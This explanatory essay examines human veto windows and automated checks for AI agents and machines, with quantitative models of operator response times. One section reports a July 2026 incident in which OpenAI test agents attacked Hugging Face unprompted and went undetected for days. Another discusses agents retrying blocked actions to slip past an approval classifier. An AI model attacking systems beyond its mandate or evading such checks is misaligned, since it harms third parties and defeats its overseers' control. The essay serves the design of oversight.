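An AI agent that carries on unless interrupted acts without waiting, so an action has normally taken effect by the time the user sees it on the screen. Interrupting the agent therefore usually stops only later actions. The user has a veto window for the action they have just seen only if the software delays it or they can undo it.

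Programmers keep a history of their files, so they can often undo a bad edit hours later if nobody has built on it. An email to a customer can't be recalled once it is sent. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) therefore recommends approval for every irreversible action, including deleting files, sending emails and making purchases, but generally not for reading files or searching the web. The exemption for reading is too broad if the files are private, because nobody can undo a disclosure.

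Anthropic estimated that 0.8% of 998,481 actions by its customers' agents were irreversible. At that rate, the 540 actions in the example would include four or five irreversible ones, which the user could read properly in about a minute. Prompting the user only for those would be a much better use of their attention than 540 prompts. But this estimate was also made by Claude from limited context, and the software would have to recognise irreversible actions before they happened.

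A delay can also give the user a restricted-time veto, as it would if a mail program held every message from an agent for 60 seconds before sending it. An approval prompt holds the action until the user answers, so they can take as long as they want to decide, but the task stalls if they are away.

The user may be absent while an agent works. Engineers at the technology company Nuro leave research agents running overnight and review the finished work in the morning, according to Anthropic. If an agent takes a harmful action while everyone is asleep, nobody can interrupt it. In the morning, the engineers can only reject actions the software has held back or undo those that are still reversible.

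One agent may therefore need several forms of oversight, as Miller's drone did. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) recommends that designers explicitly assign one to each kind of action, such as transferring money, deleting data or sending messages.

### Nine days in July 2026

In July 2026, agents run by OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI was testing the agents' cybersecurity skills, and nobody had told them to attack Hugging Face. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) dates the intrusion to 11–13 July. A late-July Fortune article (2026) gives 9 July as the start, apparently because it includes the agents' earlier activity elsewhere.

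Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI contacted the company that day without realising that its own agents were responsible, according to the programmer Simon Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*. A security alert on 19 July led OpenAI to investigate, and it discovered its agents' role on 20 July, nine days after the intrusion began and a week after it ended.

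One person could not have kept up with the agents by reading everything they wrote. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents exchanged over 70,000 messages and files in about five days, or roughly one every six seconds. At 15 seconds each, one person would need over 290 hours to read them.

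Even after the attack, the investigators had to leave much of the reading to what METR calls "often-unreliable AI agents". Ryan Greenblatt, who did most of the analysis of the agents' records, wrote that nobody could have understood the records without relying heavily on AI tools.

The agents' speed explains only part of the delay. OpenAI had automated monitors that read models' reasoning but was not running them on these tests. The company says its current monitors would have paged its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. A day is a long time in which to veto an action, but only if someone understands the warning. An OpenAI team had noticed some of the agents' unauthorised activity in late May, but the leaders who responded to a related security problem in early July did not grasp its significance.

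The claim about the monitors concerns the system in use in August, after OpenAI had studied the incident, so it does not show what the July version would have caught.

OpenAI has since changed the default for the most severe alerts. Staff must now pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Under a restricted-time veto, the machine would continue if they were unsure. But an agent that acts every 5 seconds takes 360 actions in 30 minutes. OpenAI eventually wants software to shut down the most serious cases without waiting for anyone.

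### Automated checks in place of the user's veto

Some developers already use software to stop individual actions. Anthropic made its version, auto mode, the default for new Claude Code sessions on most paid plans from 14 August 2026. In October, it announced that it would extend auto mode to most of its Claude apps.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains how auto mode screens the agent's actions. Edits inside the user's project and actions that cannot change anything, such as reading a file, go ahead immediately. A separate model checks all other actions before they take effect. It first makes a quick yes-or-no judgement that errs towards blocking, then reasons more carefully about anything it has flagged. It receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations, which might lead it to approve something it shouldn't.

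The agent must wait for the check before each action, whereas it can act before a person has time to interrupt. Fatigue also does not affect the check, which blocked 89% of the dangerous commands from the experiment with paid testers, regardless of how long the session had lasted.

One objection is that the user is now exposed to the checker's errors instead of their own. In Anthropic's earlier tests, the check mistakenly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions and let through 17% of 52 real actions that had gone beyond what users wanted. With so few cases, the true miss rate could be from about 10% to 30%. In most of the misses, the check recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up" some work has not authorised it to overwrite the work's history.

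The check did much worse in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, an independent study that used deliberately ambiguous tasks. According to Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, it missed 81% of the risky actions across 128 scenarios, partly because the agent could do many of them by editing project files, which the check does not examine. The scenarios were meant to be hard, so this is not the miss rate in everyday use. But users often give vague instructions, which is when a person's judgement about what they meant would be most useful.

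An agent can also try again after a block. If the check had a 17% chance of missing each dangerous attempt, independent of the others, an agent that made three such attempts would have a 43% chance of getting at least one through. In practice, most blocked agents probably try something safer, and the check would tend to either catch all similar attempts or miss them all.

The check is a clear improvement for someone who would otherwise approve everything, but Anthropic says it is no substitute for careful human review of high-stakes systems. Its failures are also harder for the user to notice, because a dangerous action that it misses runs without a prompt.

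After three blocked actions in a row, or 20 in a session, auto mode returns the decision to the user. The user may not have looked at the task for hours, and has to work out what the agent was trying to do before judging whether to let it continue. If auto mode has no way to ask a user, it ends the program.

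## How to test whether a veto window is long enough

The length of a veto window is the time to harm minus the machine's delays. To test whether the window is long enough, a designer has to estimate what share of wrong actions people would stop within it, because a person given 10 seconds may still be reading when the time runs out.

To stop a wrong action, a person must notice it, judge it to be wrong, and get the veto in before the window closes. So

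chance of stopping it = chance of noticing it × chance of judging it wrong × chance that the veto arrives in time

The chance that the person judges an action to be wrong covers only the actions they have noticed, and the chance that a veto arrives in time covers only the vetoes they decide to make.

### A worked example

In a hypothetical example, an operator notices 87.5% of a machine's wrong actions and judges 80% of those to be wrong. The operator therefore recognises 70% of all wrong actions (0.875 × 0.8).

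Suppose also that the operator's response times are *lognormal*, meaning that their logarithms form a bell curve. Most times are then fairly short, a few are very long, and none is negative. The median is 8 seconds, and the log standard deviation, which measures the width of the bell curve, is 0.5. About two-thirds of responses therefore take between 4.9 and 13.2 seconds.

For a window of w seconds, a median of m and a log standard deviation of s,

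share of vetoes in time = Φ[ln(w ÷ m) ÷ s]

where Φ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below the given value. In a spreadsheet, LOGNORM.DIST(10, LN(8), 0.5, TRUE) gives the answer for a 10-second window.

| Window | Vetoes that arrive in time | Wrong actions stopped |
|---|---|---|
| 5 seconds | 17% | 12% |
| 10 seconds | 67% | 47% |
| 20 seconds | 97% | 68% |

Extending the window from 5 seconds to 10 nearly quadruples the share of wrong actions the operator stops. Beyond 20 seconds, extra time barely raises that share unless it also helps the operator recognise more wrong actions. A clearer display or better training would probably help more.

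The NRC, which regulates nuclear power in the United States, uses a similar calculation in IDHEAS-ECA, its method for estimating how often people fail at a safety task. It combines Pc, the chance that they make a mistake even with enough time, and Pt, the chance that the task takes longer than the time available:

chance of failure = 1 − (1 − Pc)(1 − Pt)

For the 10-second window, Pc is 0.30 and Pt is 0.33, so the operator fails to stop 53% of wrong actions.

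The NRC's method also allows for uncertainty in the time available. Suppose the window's length varies around a median of 20 seconds, with a log standard deviation of 0.3. If the window and the response times vary independently, s becomes √(0.5² + 0.3²), or about 0.58, and the share of late vetoes rises from 3% to 6%.

### When wrong actions are rare

Suppose the machine proposes 1,000 actions, five of them wrong, and the operator vetoes 2% of the right ones. With a 10-second window, the operator stops about 2.4 wrong actions and 20 right ones, so about one veto in nine is correct.

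The operator still does more good than harm if letting a wrong action through is at least 8.5 times as bad as blocking a right one. This is easily true if the wrong action is firing at an airliner and a mistaken veto only delays a harmless task. It may not be true if a mistaken veto leaves a ship undefended.

Errors are also harder to notice when they are rare. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, cites research showing that after about half an hour, even highly motivated people cannot keep watching a display on which very little happens. If the machine in the example acts once a minute, a wrong action occurs every 3 hours 20 minutes on average. The 87.5% chance of noticing it would then be very optimistic without an alarm, and an alarm needs a way to detect suspicious actions.

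### Several windows at once

Now suppose four 20-second windows open at once, and one of the four actions is wrong. The operator cannot tell in advance which one, so they review the actions in random order and spend the usual time on each.

| Place of the wrong action in the queue | Veto arrives in time | Chance of stopping it |
|---|---|---|
| First | 97% | 68% |
| Second | 68% | 47% |
| Third | 19% | 13% |
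| Fourth | 2% | 1% |

On average, the operator stops the wrong action 32% of the time, compared with 68% when it comes alone. Each window is still 20 seconds long, so a designer who tested the windows one at a time would miss this drop.

Real operators might do better by glancing at all four and starting with the most suspicious. They might also do worse, because the calculation assumes they lose no time or concentration when switching. The NRC counts multitasking and interruption among the conditions that make mistakes more likely.

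### Response times measured in drivers

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies, nearly all in simulators, that timed drivers taking over from automated cars. Drivers first intervened an average of 2.72 seconds after a warning or hazard, but the averages for individual conditions ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds.

Much of that range reflects how much time people had. Drivers who had to brake for a bright red stop sign took 0.87 seconds on average, while drivers who saw a 60-second countdown took nearly 20 seconds. Drivers with plenty of time may check their mirrors and adjust their seat before taking over, so a driver who responded slowly might have been able to respond faster.

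Takeover times are an imperfect substitute for veto times. Responding to a takeover request is easier than vetoing in that the driver does not have to decide whether the car is making a mistake. But the driver may have to put down a phone and move their hands and feet, which takes longer than pressing a button. In the experiments that tested it, holding a device added about 1.3 seconds to the takeover time.

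Published studies often give only a mean and a standard deviation. If the times are roughly lognormal, two formulas convert these into the numbers the method needs:

s² = ln[1 + (standard deviation ÷ mean)²]

median = mean ÷ e^(s²/2)

*Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025) tabulates results for 28 groups of drivers. One group, older drivers who had been reading, took 4.33 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 1.84. The formulas give a median of 4.0 seconds and an s of 0.41. Across all 28 groups, s ranges from about 0.26 to 0.56, so the invented value of 0.5 is plausible but towards the high end.

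Experimenters commonly give drivers 7 seconds to take over. That is well above the older drivers' average, but about 8% of them would still be too late. A window long enough for 99% of them would have to be over 10 seconds. These older drivers were not in an urgent situation, though, and might have been quicker in one.

### Why the average misleads

In the invented example, the mean response time is 9.1 seconds, which is above the median because a few responses are very slow. A window of 9.1 seconds would be too short for 40% of vetoes. The window would have to be 18 seconds long to include 95% of vetoes, and 26 seconds to include 99%.

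The slowest responses matter most for safety because they are the ones that miss the deadline. In *Take-over time in highly automated vehicles* (2017), Eriksson and Stanton found that drivers who were in no danger took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to resume control. In the University of Southampton's *‘Takeover time’ in driverless cars crucial to safety* (2017), Stanton said that designers have to accommodate "the full range of response times". In *Estimating the Contributions to Human Error Probability* (2024), Jefferson, Coles and colleagues make the same argument about nuclear plants, where analysts typically reduce the time a crew needs to a single number. They warn that even a cautious number, such as the 95th percentile, can hide the risk from differences between crews and conditions.

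Published averages can also be too low. As Zhang and colleagues point out, they leave out drivers who never responded. If 5% of people never respond, operators will catch at most 95% of errors, however long the window is. An analyst has to add that 5% separately because a lognormal curve assumes that everyone responds eventually. Repeated testing can also lower the averages, because drivers were about a second faster the second time they took over and most of the studies tested each person under several conditions. An operator who meets a real emergency once in a career is more like a driver taking over for the first time.

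Another mistake is to stop timing when the person first reacts. Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, examined 2,031 takeovers on real roads in which the car was still closing on the vehicle ahead when the driver assistance switched off. In 78.5% of them, the time left until impact fell lower in the next five seconds than it had in the previous five. When drivers braked, the danger peaked on average about 1.2 seconds after the switch-off.

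Some of this delay is unavoidable because a car takes time to slow down, so a tester should time the response until the stop command takes effect, or subtract the delay from the window. The study also includes only drivers who took over, so it cannot measure how many failed to.

### Recognition takes time too

The worked example assumes that the operator recognises 70% of wrong actions whether the window is 5 seconds or 20. In practice, people with more time can check more evidence. If the operator recognises 40% of wrong actions with 5 seconds, 70% with 10 and 85% with 20, they stop 7%, 47% and 82% of them respectively. The original calculation therefore overstates the share stopped with the shortest window and understates it with the longest.

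But people with more time tend to use more of it. In experiments comparing long and short time budgets, Zhang and colleagues found that drivers took an average of 1.35 seconds longer to respond with the long one. If the median response in the 20-second window rises from 8 seconds to 12, only 85% of vetoes arrive in time, and the operator stops 72% of wrong actions instead of 82%.

Some errors are also much harder to recognise than others. Suppose half the wrong actions are obvious, and the operator recognises 90% of them with a median response time of 5 seconds. The other half are subtle, and the operator recognises only 50%, with a median of 12.8 seconds. With a 10-second window, the operator stops 83% of the obvious errors and 16% of the subtle ones. The overall figure is 49%, close to the original 47%, but it would be misleading if the subtle errors did the most damage.

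The best way around these problems is to measure directly how many wrong actions operators veto in time. A tester can plant wrong actions in a realistic exercise and give different operators windows of different lengths. It also helps to record what each operator noticed and when they acted, because failing to notice an error needs a different remedy from vetoing it too late.

The test has to be fairly large. If operators stop all of 20 planted errors, the true failure rate could still be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence. Showing that it is below 5% takes about 60 successes in a row, ideally from 60 different people, because seeing one machine error seems to make people more alert to the next. Testers should plant the errors in exercises rather than in the working system, since Bainbridge warns that operators will stop trusting a computer that is deliberately made to fail more often.

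### Bainbridge's objection

Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, argued that if designers can fully specify how to make a decision, a computer can make it faster than a person, using more data and more precise criteria. She concluded that a person cannot check "in real-time that the computer is following its rules correctly" and can at most judge whether the result seems acceptable. But if the designers brought in the computer because human judgement was not good enough, it is unclear why human judgement should decide which of its results to accept.

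If she is right, no practical window is long enough for some decisions. An operator who needs 10 minutes to repeat a calculation gains little from 20 seconds instead of 10. Their vetoes would be mostly guesses, and when the automation rarely errs, guessing blocks many more right actions than wrong ones.

But people may have information that the machine lacks. A pilot may see an aircraft without a transponder, and an office worker may know that a customer has just cancelled an order. Both can tell that the machine's answer is wrong without repeating its calculation. Bainbridge's argument is about decisions that designers can fully specify, so it does not rule out this kind of check.

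Information that the machine lacks justifies a veto only where the operator has it and can use it quickly. If the operator has it in 30% of cases and otherwise sees only what the machine sees, they will probably recognise little more than 30% of wrong actions. Before adding a veto, a designer should therefore be able to say what the operator is likely to know that the machine does not.

An operator's knowledge also depends on what they were doing before the window opened. Bainbridge describes plant operators who came to the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone who has to step in suddenly has no time for this and must act on very little information. However, *Shared control versus traded control in driving* (de Winter, Petermeijer and Abbink, 2022) cites experiments in which automation made drivers more aware of the road, probably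 because motivated drivers used their spare attention to watch it.

Bainbridge thought that if a person must check the details of a computer's decisions, the computer should make them by methods and at a speed the person can follow, even if this is less efficient. This gives up some of the speed that made automation attractive.

### Comparing the remedies

A designer who finds that a window is too short can try several remedies. The table applies them to the earlier example of 1,000 actions, five of them wrong, with a 10-second window and recognition kept at 70%. The size of each improvement is invented, so the results illustrate how the remedies work but can't be used to rank them.

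| Remedy | Wrong actions that still go ahead | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.6 of 5 | |
| Warn 10 seconds earlier | 1.6 | More needless warnings |
| Hold unless the operator approves in time | 1.0 | Blocks about 326 right actions because approval is late |
| Begin with a reversible step that gains 5 seconds | 1.9 | The first step may itself do harm |
| Allow an abort for 10 seconds after launch | 1.6 | The operator must keep checking after launch |
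| Set limits that block four of the five wrong actions | 0.5 | Fails against errors nobody foresaw |

An earlier warning is useful if the machine can predict trouble reliably, but it can also come too early. Liang and colleagues note that drivers may mistake a very early request to take over for a false alarm, which is dangerous if they ignore it. They suggest predicting how long each driver will need and adding a buffer. In the studies they tabulate, the recommended time was on average 6 seconds longer than drivers took to respond.

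A hold is the safest choice when waiting does little harm, as with an email that can go out an hour later. The table assumes that the operator never approves an action just to keep things moving, though tired people often do. Bainbridge goes further and recommends automatic shutdown where stopping a process is simple and inexpensive. An aircraft cannot stop in flight, so its designers need a different default.

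A machine can give a person more time to decide by first taking a mild, reversible step. Suppose a car travelling at 30 metres a second is 200 metres from an obstacle and will reach it in 6.7 seconds. If the car immediately starts to brake gently, at 2 metres per second squared, it will reach the obstacle in 10 seconds, travelling at 10 metres a second. The driver gains 3.3 seconds, and a collision would be much less severe. If there is no obstacle, the driver can speed up again, although gentle braking could still surprise the car behind.

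Letting the operator abort after launch adds as much time as an early warning of the same length, but without the extra warnings. It works only if the operator has a reason to look again after launch. Someone who has just decided to fire is unlikely to look for evidence against that decision, so a second person may be a better choice to hold the abort button. The machine must also be able to abort safely whenever the button is available, because a half-finished payment or a half-closed valve may be worse than a completed action or none.

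Limits set in advance, like those that commanders place on weapons, do not depend on anyone's reaction time. They can also reduce the number of veto windows that open together. If they settle three of the four simultaneous actions in the earlier example and leave the wrong one for the operator, the chance of stopping it rises from 32% back to 68%. But if the wrong action is among the three, nobody reviews it.

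Some failures happen too fast for a person to respond in time. Bainbridge argued that failures that develop within a few seconds, with no earlier sign of trouble, need a reliable automatic response, whatever it costs. If that isn't possible and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, she thought the system should not be built.
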